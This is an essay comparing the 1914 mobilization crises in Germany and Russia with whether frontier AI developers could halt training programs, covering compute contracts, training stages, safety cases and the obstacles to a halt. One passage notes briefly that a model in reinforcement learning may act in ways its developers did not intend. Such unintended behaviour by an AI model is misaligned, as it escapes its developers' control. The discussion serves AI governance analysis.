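# Can a frontier AI program halt once committed? The question read through the mobilization timetables of 1914

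## Mobilization in 1914 and an AI program today: what each commits to

A state mobilizes its army for war by calling up reservists, equipping their units and moving them by rail to where they will fight. In late July and early August 1914, four of Europe's great powers did this within days of each other. Austria-Hungary had gone to war with Serbia after the murder of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Russia mobilized to support Serbia, Germany mobilized in response to Russia, and France, Russia's ally, mobilized too. The German emperor and the Russian tsar each tried to stop or redirect their army's mobilization, but their generals told them the railway schedules did not allow it.

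Companies that build the most capable AI models may also have to halt a large program one day. Several have named a threshold of capability or risk at which they say they will stop or add safeguards. By the time a model reaches that threshold, the company will have ordered chips and electricity years ahead, signed contracts with suppliers and taken investors' money. Whether it can stop then depends a good deal on these commitments.

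### How an army mobilized

In 1914, calling up the reservists multiplied the German and Austro-Hungarian armies by about 2.8 and the French and Russian armies by about 2.5, according to figures from the historian Niall Ferguson that the political scientist Van Evera cites in *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*. The reservists were spread across each country, so planners had to work out in advance which train each man would board and where his rifle, horse and food would be waiting.

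In Germany that was the job of the General Staff, the army's planning body. *Mobilization-3-Planning*, a page from a history of the German army, describes a yearly cycle that began on 1 April, when every corps received new orders and rewrote its calendar to match. The calendar was so secret that the staff officer responsible had to do all the work himself, without clerks. It depended on a military timetable for the whole rail network. *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, from the same history, describes the basic unit as a standard train of 600 tons moving at 30 kilometres an hour, with one leaving every 20 minutes on a double-track line and every 40 minutes on a single track. The planners chose the slow speed to leave some slack for breakdowns.

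The German sequence began with preparatory measures on 31 July, when the government declared an "imminent danger of war". This was not yet mobilization, but according to *Mobilization-1914*, post offices sent the news to 106 infantry brigades, the railway section requisitioned 30,000 locomotives and 800,000 freight cars, and the first empty trains started moving at once.

The Kaiser next signed the call-up order, on 1 August. Its text, reprinted in *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, makes 2 August the first day of mobilization, and planners counted everything else from that date. Mobilization also put the whole country under a state of siege, so the generals commanding the army's regional corps took over much of the civilian authorities' power. For the first five days the trains mostly carried reservists to join their units, along with coal for the navy and, in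 the east, families and cattle leaving the border. Ordinary civilian traffic stopped on the third day.

On the evening of the fifth day a second wave began carrying finished units to the frontier, and it continued until about the fourteenth day. This was the concentration (in German, *Aufmarsch*), the last stage of mobilization, in which the armies assembled by timetable. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* reports that one army corps filled about 140 trains with some 6,000 cars, nearly half of them for horses. At the usual 20 trains a day, the corps took a week to arrive. Some troops from Pomerania and Silesia, at the far end of the country, spent up to four days on their trains and then marched another 50 kilometres or more.

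Most of this traffic had to cross the Rhine, and the crossings limited how many trains could run. The same history counts 15 railway bridges carrying a total of 563 trains a day, and says a train crossed the Hohenzollern bridge at Cologne every ten minutes. Evening Post's *German Mobilisation* (1914), a wartime newspaper item, gives 26 bridges. Thirteen double-track lines led to the western frontier. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* assigns 660 trains a day to each line, but at one train every 20 minutes a line can take only 72, so 660 must be the total for all thirteen.

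Sources differ on the totals for Germany's mobilization. The usual figures are 20,800 trains, 2.07 million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies, planned to the minute over 20 days. A blog post, *the backbone of total war trains in ww1* (2017), gives 11,100 trains, 3.1 million men and 860,000 horses. The two sets of figures probably describe different movements, because 118,000 horses, at eight to a car, would equip only about five army corps, and Germany had dozens. The 20,800 trains most likely filled up the units first, and the 11,100 then took them to the front. If so, many of the same men appear in both counts.

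### Why the German plan ran straight into an attack

Mobilization in this sense ends with armies at a frontier, where in principle they can stay. Germany's armies could not, because of the country's war plan.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and wanted to avoid a long war against both. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, describes the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, left to his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, in December 1905. The German armies would march through Belgium and the Netherlands to get around the French border fortresses, destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilizing, and then turn east against Russia. Moltke kept the outline but dropped the march through the Netherlands, because he wanted a neutral country through which a blockaded Germany could still trade.

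That left a much narrower corridor, blocked by the Belgian fortress of Liège. Two German armies had to pass through it, so Moltke's plan required a surprise attack on Liège by the fourth day of mobilization, long before the main force was ready. Six brigades went to the border near Aachen at peacetime strength, and their reservists were to catch up during the assault. A separate division had to seize Luxembourg before dawn on the first day, since the timetable used Luxembourg's railways. German mobilization therefore included invading two neutral countries as an early step. According to Van Evera, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the head of the civilian government, did not learn of the planned attack on Liège until 31 July.

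Van Evera gives a second reason why mobilization meant war for Germany. Germany would finish mobilizing before its enemies, giving it a brief advantage that its generals felt they had to use.

Germany also had no alternative plan. Until 1913 the General Staff had kept a separate plan for sending most of the army east. Moltke cancelled it, and from April of that year the only current plan put seven of Germany's eight armies in the west. As Stein points out, Germany could no longer fight Russia without first fighting France. Stein adds that the political leadership had approved the war planning, so the generals had not simply taken the decision out of civilian hands.

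It is less clear how rigid the rest of the plan was. Stein describes Schlieffen's version as fixing a destination for each day's march. Université de Liège's *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014) reports a different view from the historian Christophe Bechet, who divides a war plan into four phases. He considers the first three (the call-up, the rail journey and the unloading near the front) fairly strict, and the opening operations much looser. Events at Liège fit Bechet's view reasonably well. The Germans finished taking the fortress only on 16 August, eleven days late, but the main advance through Belgium still went ahead.

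French and Russian mobilization had no equivalent of Liège. No step in either lay on foreign soil, so both armies could in principle assemble and wait, even though both countries had offensive plans and the French effort took 10,000 trains, according to Ham's *War by train timetable*. The French president also insisted on keeping troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

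In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor used facts like these to explain the whole war. He argued that no government had set out to start a general European war. In his account, each used mobilization as a threat, but the schedules, fixed years before and too intricate to change in a crisis, forced the statesmen into fighting. Historians still dispute this thesis.

### The stages of an AI program

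A frontier AI program is the people, chips, data centers, contracts and training runs that a company or state uses to build its most capable models. It also moves through stages, some much easier to back out of than others.

An AI program's first commitment is to buy computing capacity, years before there is any model to worry about. Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips and the electricity to run them, and suppliers need long notice. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has the best-documented obligations because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its headline figure from the company's filing of 10 November. Most of that sum is for computing. About $71 billion of it falls due within a year, and roughly half before the end of 2030.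 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much.

Some of these contracts are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses what it has ordered, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its deal with SpaceX is looser. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The notice period is 90 days, and the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

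A contract for computing commits the buyer to pay, but usually not to train anything in particular. The buyer can also use the same machines to answer customers' questions. A company could therefore stop training a dangerous model without breaking its contracts, although it might struggle to earn enough to make all the payments.

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. It occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. Developers save copies of the unfinished model along the way, so a company that stops a run can resume it later from the last copy. The company still loses time, pays for idle machines, and may lose its lead over a competitor.

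After that comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as thousands of programming problems, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. A company can stop this stage in the same way. It may have a more pressing reason to do so, because a model in RL is already acting, sometimes with software tools, and can do something its developers did not intend. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the full version, a rigorous evidence-based argument about risk, as a goal to work towards. Even a modest version would require somebody to decide at regular points whether each run should continue.

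A company usually gives a finished model to its own staff first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a distinct stage between research and external deployment, with separate alignment tests (checks on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring. Withdrawing a model at this stage is technically simple, but it gets harder as employees come to depend on the model for their work, particularly if that work includes building the next one.

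The last stage is release. If customers use the model through the company's servers, the company can still switch it off, though doing so would break whatever they have built on it. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the only step in the sequence that nobody can reverse, because anyone can then copy and run them. A developer also cannot really unlearn how it built a model, so it could start again even after a complete halt.

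### Halts, delays and promises

Here, a halt stops work already under way, as when a company interrupts a training run. A delay postpones work that has not begun, as when a company puts off its next run until its security is better. Pacing slows progress without stopping it, as when a company adds a safety review between stages and accepts that each model will take longer.

A single event can be described by more than one of these words. In August 2026 OpenAI interrupted some of its training after a security incident and early signs that an upcoming model might cross one of its thresholds for hacking ability. OpenAI's announcement was titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the decision as a pause in frontier training, which counts as a halt in the sense used here.

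It is also unclear whether anyone should believe a promise to halt at some future threshold. A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect to be kept because keeping it will still be possible and worthwhile when the time comes. Either condition can fail without the other. If Germany had promised France in July 1914 to fight only Russia, there would have been good reason to doubt that the Kaiser could keep his word, however sincere he was, because his General Staff had no current plan for a war in the east alone. An AI company might be able to stop but no longer find it worthwhile, because a competitor is a month behind and a large payment is due.

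A promise is more believable when the person making it gives up some means of breaking it, or makes a breach damaging to themselves and easy to see. France's ten-kilometre line worked a little like this. French generals gave up the advantage of a sudden strike, which made France's claim to be defending itself easier to believe. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an outside inspector who is free to publish, or a law that penalizes carrying on past the threshold.

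### Four kinds of obstacle

Even if someone with authority orders a halt, things can still go wrong in several ways that need different remedies.

A mechanical obstacle exists when the machinery cannot physically stop in time. An army corps moving by rail in August 1914 was spread over a week of trains, so stopping them could leave its infantry in one province and its guns in another. With computers this obstacle can be very small. OpenAI says it can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

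An organizational obstacle comes from people and procedure. There is no plan for stopping, no habit of it, or no clear authority to order it, or the people involved are set on continuing. Hamilton and Herwig (2004), in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, point out that both Tsar Nicholas and Kaiser Wilhelm said "no" to war during the crisis, but that each man's small circle of advisers talked him out of it.

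An obstacle to halting is strategic when stopping is possible but would leave one exposed to a rival who does not stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do. In his reading, it will not slow development on its own because it thinks a slowdown would do no good unless the whole industry joined.

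Finally, the obstacle is financial when money already spent, borrowed or promised makes stopping costly. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the same prospectus, much of it payable regardless of use. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a long halt sent them to a competitor, Anthropic would lose the revenue and still owe much of the money.

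## Germany, 1 August 1914: the Kaiser orders the march west to stop

Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilize at five in the afternoon on Saturday 1 August 1914. Soon afterwards he wanted to change the plan because a telegram from London seemed to offer him a war against Russia alone. He spent the evening arguing with Moltke, his chief of the General Staff, over whether armies due to leave for the French frontier could go east instead. He managed to hold back one division. By midnight the offer had collapsed and the original plan was running again.

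Moltke's *Erinnerungen* (1922) contains the fullest account of that evening. He wrote the account in November 1914, when he was ill and had no notes to hand, and warned that some of his dates might be wrong. He meant it only for his wife, who published it after his death to defend his reputation.

### From the mobilization order to midnight

The telegram came from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. That morning the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had sent his private secretary to the embassy and then telephoned to ask whether Germany would leave France alone if France stayed neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. Lichnowsky said yes, on his own responsibility. At 11:14 he wired Berlin that if Germany did not attack France, Britain "would remain neutral and would guarantee France's passivity" (quoted in Valone 1988, *There Must Be Some Misunderstanding*).

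Moltke was on his way back from the palace when he received an order to return. He found the Kaiser, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, the war minister and a few others in high spirits. "So we simply march the whole army to the east!" the Kaiser told him. Moltke said that this was impossible. He explained that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, which took a full year of hard work to prepare and could not be changed once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, Moltke said, the Kaiser would have a disorderly crowd of armed men with nothing to eat.

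"Your uncle would have given me a different answer," the Kaiser replied. The uncle, Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, had led Germany to victory over France in 1871. The remark had some basis. According to StrategyPage, the field marshal's first war plan after that victory kept nine army corps in the west and sent the other nine against Russia.

Many English readers know this exchange from the historian Barbara Tuchman, whose version Chicago Boyz (2018) quotes. The words she gives the two men closely match Moltke's memoir, but her picture of 11,000 trains tangled in ruin does not come from there. Moltke wrote only that every train ran to the minute, in a passage about Luxembourg.

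Moltke also objected that an army marching into Russia would have a mobilized France at its back. He remembered telling the Kaiser that France was already mobilizing, but he may have misremembered when he said it, because the German embassy's report of the French order did not reach Berlin until around nine that evening.

Moltke and the Kaiser eventually agreed to complete the deployment on both fronts as planned. Moltke said he could then send as much of the army east as the Kaiser liked. He also wanted France to hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul temporarily, as a guarantee. The others refused to ask for this, because it would have shown distrust of Britain.

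Soon after seven, the Kaiser and Bethmann each sent a telegram to London. The Kaiser told King George V that for technical reasons he could no longer countermand mobilization, but that if Britain guaranteed French neutrality with its fleet and army, he would "employ my troops elsewhere" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). Bethmann promised that German troops would not cross the French frontier before seven on Monday evening, 3 August, to give Britain time to agree. Under his terms, Britain would have to guarantee French neutrality until the war with Russia was over, and Germany alone would decide when that was. Germany's ambassador in St Petersburg delivered the declaration of war on Russia that same evening, so Germany would have been at war even if Britain had agreed to everything.

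The decision about Luxembourg could not wait for a reply, because the 16th Division, based at Trier, was due to occupy it before dawn. Bethmann said this must not happen, because it would threaten France directly and make the British guarantee worthless. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told an aide to telegraph the division to stay out. Moltke protested that the army needed Luxembourg's railways, and was told to use others. He went home and wept. When an officer brought him the written confirmation of the order, which had already gone out by telephone, he slammed his pen on the table and refused to sign it.

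Some soldiers had already crossed into Luxembourg. Soon after nine Paul Eyschen, the head of its government, telegraphed Berlin that Prussian troops, apparently from the 69th Regiment at Trier, had occupied the railway station at Ulflingen and torn up some track. He assumed this was a mistake and expected an apology. It is not clear whether the men had set out before the halt order reached them.

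By then the British offer had already collapsed in London. Lichnowsky had met Grey again at half past three (half past four in Berlin), shortly before the Kaiser signed the mobilization order. *Understanding the 'misunderstanding' of 1 August 1914* (Wilson, 1994) cites a diary which says that Lichnowsky, on his way from the meeting, told a newspaper editor in St James's Park that Britain would probably side with France. But his report of the meeting reached Berlin only after ten. In the meantime the Kaiser had read an earlier, even more hopeful telegram suggesting that Britain might stay neutral even if Germany fought France as well as Russia.

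At eleven the Kaiser called Moltke back to the palace and showed him a telegram from George V, who knew nothing of any guarantee and thought Lichnowsky must have misunderstood. "Now you can do what you like," the Kaiser said. Moltke telegraphed the 16th Division to go into Luxembourg. To give some reason for the change, he added that news of French mobilization had just come in. At about the same hour, Bethmann was still telegraphing Vienna and Rome that he hoped to accept the British proposal.

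During the night, advance parties of the 29th and 69th Regiments entered Luxembourg by bicycle, car and train. They met no resistance and secured the bridges and railways, according to a history of the Marne campaign reposted as *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020).

Historians disagree about whether there was a misunderstanding. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought Lichnowsky could hardly have misheard both Grey's secretary and Grey himself. Valone argues that Grey meant what he said. While Grey was unsure that the cabinet would support a war, he looked for a deal that would let a neutral Britain salvage something from the crisis. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, thinks Grey mattered much less than his critics or defenders suppose, because Berlin was going to war whatever he did. That is easier to accept for the crisis as a whole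 than for this evening, when a report of Grey's words changed a German order, though only about which enemy to fight.

### Holding the advance for a few hours

The army could halt, because the 16th Division did. The Kaiser's order went out by about seven in the evening, and Moltke reversed it after eleven. The division still entered Luxembourg on 2 August, the day the plan required, and there is no sign that the delay upset the timetable.

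It was an easy test, though, because it involved a single division near its own barracks on the night before mobilization formally began. A halt in the second week, with whole corps moving by rail, would have been much harder to carry out and to undo.

The men at Ulflingen also show that a halt can stop an army's advance and still fail to achieve its political purpose. Bethmann wanted Luxembourg left alone so that France would not feel threatened. A small party at one railway station made no difference to the German deployment, but France could have taken it as the start of an invasion.

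Moltke was convinced that the Kaiser would never have signed the mobilization order if Lichnowsky's telegram had arrived half an hour sooner. Germany could then have delayed mobilization instead of having to halt it.

### Sending the army east

Moltke had a much stronger case when he said he could not send the whole army east. The General Staff had dropped its separate eastern plan in 1913, so the last version was at least sixteen months out of date.

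His memoir suggests why he had dropped the eastern plan. In earlier years the Foreign Office had told him that France might stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. He thought this very unlikely and replied bluntly that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt, Germany must declare war on France at once. An eastern plan was therefore for a war he did not expect to fight. It was probably also a burden, since the staff would have had to revise two complete sets of timetables every year.

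The best-known challenge to Moltke came from Hermann von Staabs, a retired general and former head of the General Staff's railway section, three years after Moltke's memoir appeared. According to Weapons and Warfare, Staabs used tables and charts in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts", 1925) to show how the railways could have moved four armies from the west to fight Russia. Tuchman, in *The Guns of August* (1962), adds that he thought they could have been in place by 15 August, leaving three armies to defend the west.

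The plan's figures make this look possible, at least for the trains. 15 August was the fourteenth day of mobilization, when the western concentration was due to finish. The trains carrying reservists in the first five days would have run much the same way for either front, so the planners had until the evening of 6 August to give the first corps a new destination.

Four armies of four or five corps each, at 140 trains a corps, would need roughly 2,200 to 2,800 trains. A double-track line could take 72 a day. Five such lines to the east, if free, could carry the four armies in six to eight days. This is only a rough check, because it assumes the number of lines and ignores the time needed to return empty trains.

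It also leaves out most of what Moltke was worried about. The staff would have had five days to do work that normally took a year. They would have had to find stations where each corps could unload, find food and fodder for its arrival, and keep the armies staying in the west supplied while rewriting everyone else's orders. Staabs had years to work on the problem and knew how the war had gone. His figures are reasonable evidence that the railways had the capacity, but much weaker evidence that anybody could have organized the move in time.

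Staabs's book also calls for caution. Wilhelm Groener ran the railway section in August 1914, while Staabs was commanding an infantry division in East Prussia, so Staabs would not have had to carry out the change, although Tuchman describes him as the man who would. His book is an expert's opinion, published when many retired officers were blaming Moltke for losing the war. Zuber, a historian of German war planning, describes how Groener and others claimed in the 1920s that Schlieffen had left a nearly infallible plan and that Moltke had failed to understand it.

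Zuber argues that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was never a working war plan, and that these officers exaggerated its importance after the war. Terence Holmes and Annika Mombauer have defended versions of the older view that it guided German strategy. The dispute bears on how flexible German planning was in Schlieffen's day, but it makes little difference to 1 August 1914, because an eastern deployment needed a current timetable and the General Staff no longer had one.

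Other strategies existed on paper. The military historian Hans Delbrück argued that Germany should have stayed on the defensive against France. It would then not have needed to march through Belgium, and Britain might have remained neutral, at least for longer. But *Hans Delbrück über den deutschen Aufmarsch von 1914* reports that he thought this required preparing the economy for a long war, which Germany had not done because Schlieffen did not believe modern wars could last. Moltke writes that the General Staff had considered a defensive war several times and always rejected it because it wanted to fight on enemy soil. Germany could have chosen a different strategy in 1910 or 1912, but by the evening of 1 August 1914 it was very late to do so.

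### Mobilizing and then waiting

Moltke's compromise with the Kaiser and the Kaiser's telegram to George V both assumed that the armies could finish assembling in the west and then stay where they were, or move east later. An early draft of the telegram said that mobilization had to continue until all the troops had left their trains. Grey had a similar idea. At the afternoon meeting he asked Lichnowsky whether France and Germany could stand armed on their frontier during a war with Russia without attacking each other. He admitted that it would be hard to keep both armies idle.

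The railways did not rule this out. The greater problem was the surprise attack on Liège, due on 5 August. Moltke's main aim was to capture the railway from Aachen to Liège before the Belgians could wreck it. German trains later used that line to reach Brussels and then Saint-Quentin in France.

Waiting would have put all this at risk. Belgium had ordered general mobilization on 1 August. General Gérard Leman, the governor of Liège, had about 25,000 regular troops, 4,500 garrison troops and some 12,000 reservists and militia, according to *El labrador y la serpiente*. With another week he could have strengthened the defences and prepared the railway for demolition.

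Bethmann's promise to stay out of France until Monday evening therefore did not disrupt the plan, because it expired before the attack on Liège was due. It also did not mention Belgium. A promise to wait until 10 August would have meant giving up the surprise attack, and perhaps the whole route into France. The armies could still have waited at the frontier, but the General Staff believed that this would throw away their best chance of winning.

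Moltke did not trust the French to wait either. He thought two mobilized countries could not peacefully agree to leave each other alone, so he asked for Verdun and Toul. A French promise of neutrality would mean little to him if France could break it as soon as the German army was busy in Russia. No railway timetable could have removed this strategic obstacle.

### Where the obstacles came from

The railways were an obstacle only to the Kaiser's wish to send the army east, and much of that difficulty came from the decision, which Moltke had helped to make the year before, to stop updating the eastern timetable. With a current timetable, Moltke could have given it to the railway section that evening, and the same engines would have run on the same tracks. Without one, he was probably right that he could not improvise the deployment. An AI company that never worked out how to stop a large training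 run safely could end up in a similar position, and its engineers might honestly say that they could not do it at short notice.

The Kaiser had formal authority. Hamilton and Herwig note that the German constitution gave him alone the power to declare war, subject to the approval of the legislature's upper house. But he had little practice in overruling his generals. Moltke had accepted his post in 1906 only on condition that the Kaiser stay out of military affairs, according to DW's *Helmuth von Moltke*. Moltke's widow writes that the Kaiser kept to this through eight years of peace and first broke it on 1 August.

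The Kaiser also had only Moltke's expert opinion. In Moltke's account, nobody sends for a railway officer to check what he said about the east. 1914-1918-Online reports that the historian Gerhard Ritter later criticized Bethmann for accepting military necessity without question, though Bethmann did question it over Luxembourg and got his way. But neither Bethmann nor the Kaiser could judge a claim about thousands of trains.

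Moltke refused to sign the halt order because, as he explains it, the troops would take it as a sign of uncertainty if his first signature of the war revoked something already prepared. His refusal had little to do with trains. He told his staff officer to do what he liked with the paper, then sat in his room doing nothing until the Kaiser sent for him at eleven. If the British offer had been real, Moltke, who was in charge of Germany's deployment, would have needed to start redrawing it that night.

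## Russia, 29 to 31 July 1914: a mobilization cancelled and reissued

On the evening of 29 July 1914, three days before the Kaiser held back one division, Tsar Nicholas II cancelled the mobilization of the whole Russian army. The telegraph office in St Petersburg had been about to send out the order. The next afternoon the Tsar's advisers persuaded him to reissue it, and it went out about twenty hours late.

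Historians know much of this from General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian General Staff's mobilization section and took the order to the telegraph office himself. He published his memoir in Belgrade in 1921, as an exile from the Russian civil war. Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as Provocation"), describes how the German, French and English press immediately used it in the dispute over who had caused the war. An early response, *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914* by Frantz, an archivist at Germany's Reichsarchiv, summarizes the memoir at length and disputes its claim that Germany wanted to fight.

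### The partial plan

Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, with 48 hours to accept. On 25 July the Tsar approved a "preparatory period", which began the next day. Winston Churchill, in *The Unknown War* (1931), compares this period to the "imminent danger of war" that Germany declared on 31 July. Regiments broke off their summer manoeuvres and went back to barracks, cadets received their commissions early, and the fortress of Kovno, near the German border, went onto a war footing. According to Tarasov, Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, historians of the Russian army, found no orders from 24 or 25 July to move units towards the frontier.

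The Tsar also let his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, decide when to order a partial mobilization. It would cover the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts, and so threaten Austria-Hungary but not Germany. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, explained the plan to the German military attaché, whose report of 27 July appears in the German Foreign Office's *The German White-Book* (1914), a collection of documents Berlin published to defend its conduct. Sukhomlinov promised that Russia would under no circumstances mobilize the Warsaw, Vilna and St Petersburg districts, which faced Germany. The attaché answered that even a partial mobilization would look very menacing.

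Germany's position was unclear. On the same day its foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the British and Russian ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. Two days later the German ambassador in St Petersburg, Count Pourtalès, warned Sazonov that Germany would have to mobilize if Russia took its measures any further. Sazonov had chosen the partial plan partly because he thought Germany would tolerate it, and the warning removed that reason.

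### Why the staff objected

On 24 July the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, asked Dobrorolsky to bring him the papers for a partial mobilization. Dobrorolsky replied that the staff's plans for 1914 did not include one. The staff would have to improvise a whole new deployment against Austria-Hungary.

The Warsaw district made this especially hard. It jutted westward between German East Prussia and Austrian Galicia, and many units from Moscow and Kazan were supposed to assemble inside it. If Russia did not mobilize the district, in order to reassure Germany, those units would have to assemble elsewhere, and nothing would cover the northern side of Galicia. Russia would also have only 13 army corps against Austria-Hungary instead of the 16 its war plan required.

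Reservists were a further difficulty because the interior districts of Moscow and Kazan supplied men to regiments in other districts as well as their own. A reservist in Moscow might belong to a regiment near Warsaw. In a partial mobilization, the staff could leave him at home or put him into a different regiment going south. If Germany then entered the war, his own regiment would need him when he might already be on a train to Kiev.

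A timetable for general mobilization also depends on engines and wagons starting from their peacetime positions. After several days of partial mobilization, many would be on the lines to the south, and the staff would have to collect them before the general timetable could work.

The staff therefore feared that Russia would mobilize against Austria-Hungary and then, a few days later, have to mobilize against Germany as well. In a conversation excerpted in *Russian Mobilization*, a Russian official told the French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, late on 29 July that a partial mobilization was possible "only at the price of dislocating the entire machinery of general mobilization". He said that if Germany entered the war the next day, Russia could not defend its borders in Poland and opposite East Prussia.

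Historians accept different versions of this argument. Sean McMeekin, who thinks Russia bears much of the blame for the war, says that a partial mobilization without Warsaw's railways was technically impossible, and calls the plan a diplomatic trick to impress France and Britain. But as Tarasov points out, Dobrorolsky himself took a milder view in a second version of his memoir, published in 1929. He wrote there that the four districts could have mobilized without delay, and that disaster would have come only if a general mobilization had to follow.

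Dobrorolsky's milder version is more convincing, and it makes the case against partial mobilization depend on a political judgment about whether Germany would fight. Partial mobilization was reckless if Germany was likely to fight, but general mobilization was worse if Germany might stay out, because it would almost certainly bring Germany in. Frantz accepts the military reasoning but says the Russian staff must have known how Germany would respond to a general mobilization. Dobrorolsky thought war with both powers was the most likely outcome, so the objection to partial mobilization seemed purely technical to him.

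The events that followed are only a weak test of his fears. Russia began a partial mobilization and then switched to a general one, and Churchill writes that the army still assembled on time. But the partial order had been out for only about eighteen hours, so few trains can have been in the wrong place.

The missing plan was also a temporary problem. Russia had begun reforming its army in 1913, and the staff hoped that each district would be able to mobilize on its own by the end of 1914. If the crisis had come six months later, Sazonov might have had a partial plan that his generals could carry out.

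### The order of 29 July

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. According to Dobrorolsky, Sazonov had until then believed that a partial mobilization would help keep the peace, but he now told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable. That evening the staff drew up two decrees for the Tsar, one for partial mobilization and one for general mobilization.

The next morning Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolsky the general order, signed by the Tsar, which made 30 July the first day of mobilization. Three ministers also had to sign, and Dobrorolsky spent most of the day finding them. He found the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, praying in his office. The navy minister, Ivan Grigorovich, could not believe what he was reading and said that the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany.

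Meanwhile the Tsar and the Kaiser, who were cousins by marriage, were exchanging telegrams in English, signed "Nicky" and "Willy" and reproduced in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. Early that morning the Tsar had begged the Kaiser to restrain Austria-Hungary, saying that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure" forced upon him and have to take measures that would lead to war. At 6:30 p.m. the Kaiser replied that Russia could remain a spectator of the war with Serbia. He offered to keep working for direct talks between St Petersburg and Vienna, but warned that Russian military measures would endanger his position as mediator.

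At about half past nine Dobrorolsky was at the telegraph office, ready to send the order, when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop him because the Tsar now wanted only the partial mobilization. Churchill attributes the change to the Kaiser's evening telegram, but says it arrived at 9:40, about ten minutes after the call. One of the times may be slightly wrong, or the Tsar may have been thinking of the Kaiser's first telegram, which he had already called "conciliatory and friendly".

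Neither telegram offered Russia much, since the Kaiser still defended Austria-Hungary's war on Serbia. But the Tsar was looking for a reason to wait, and he knew he was overruling his experts. Yanushkevich passed on a message that the Tsar took full responsibility, that the soldiers had done everything they could to get a general mobilization, and that the Tsar had decided against it.

Stopping the order at that point was easy because nobody outside the capital had received it yet. The Tsar also had clear authority to stop it, and his officers obeyed. The partial mobilization order went out instead at around midnight.

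The Tsar then tried to stop the partial mobilization too, but Sazonov and Yanushkevich persuaded him that this was impossible. A courtier, Prince Troubetzkoy, told a German officer at the Russian court much the same. The officer's telegram of 30 July, printed by the German Foreign Office, dates their conversation to the day before. If that date and the midnight time Dobrorolsky gives are both right, the partial order had not yet left the telegraph office when the Tsar heard that he could not retreat. Russia had already announced the measure to Berlin, and retreating at that hour would have embarrassed the government and angered the generals, but no trains would have had to turn around.

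### Making the second order stick

On the morning of 30 July Yanushkevich tried to win over Sazonov, because the Tsar had already refused the soldiers. This time he made a political argument. With Russia only partly mobilized, he said, the Kaiser could extract a promise of neutrality from France and then declare war on Russia while its army was stuck halfway through the process. Reports of German military preparations were also reaching St Petersburg, and they strengthened his case.

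*Tsar and the War*, a 1927 newspaper summary of Sazonov's own account, available in Papers Past, says that Yanushkevich considered immediate mobilization of all Russia's forces the only means of safety. Sazonov telephoned the palace at Peterhof to ask for an audience. When they met, the Tsar resisted, speaking of the thousands of men he would be sending to their deaths. Sazonov insisted that if war was coming, Russia must meet it fully armed, and the Tsar gave way.

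Sazonov then telephoned Yanushkevich with the news. In Dobrorolsky's account, Sazonov said, "Give your orders, General, and then disappear for the whole day." In another well-known version, he told Yanushkevich that he could now smash his telephone. In both versions, the purpose was to keep the Tsar, who had reversed himself by telephone the night before, from calling Yanushkevich to do so again.

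For several hours, the Tsar could still have cancelled the mobilization by stopping one message. Dobrorolsky puts Sazonov's call at about one in the afternoon and the dispatch of the order at a few minutes past six. Churchill has the Tsar signing at four, which fits better with an afternoon audience and leaves about two hours before dispatch. The officers only had to keep the Tsar from reaching Yanushkevich until the telegrams had gone. After that, he would have had to send a new order to every district and bring back men who had already left home.

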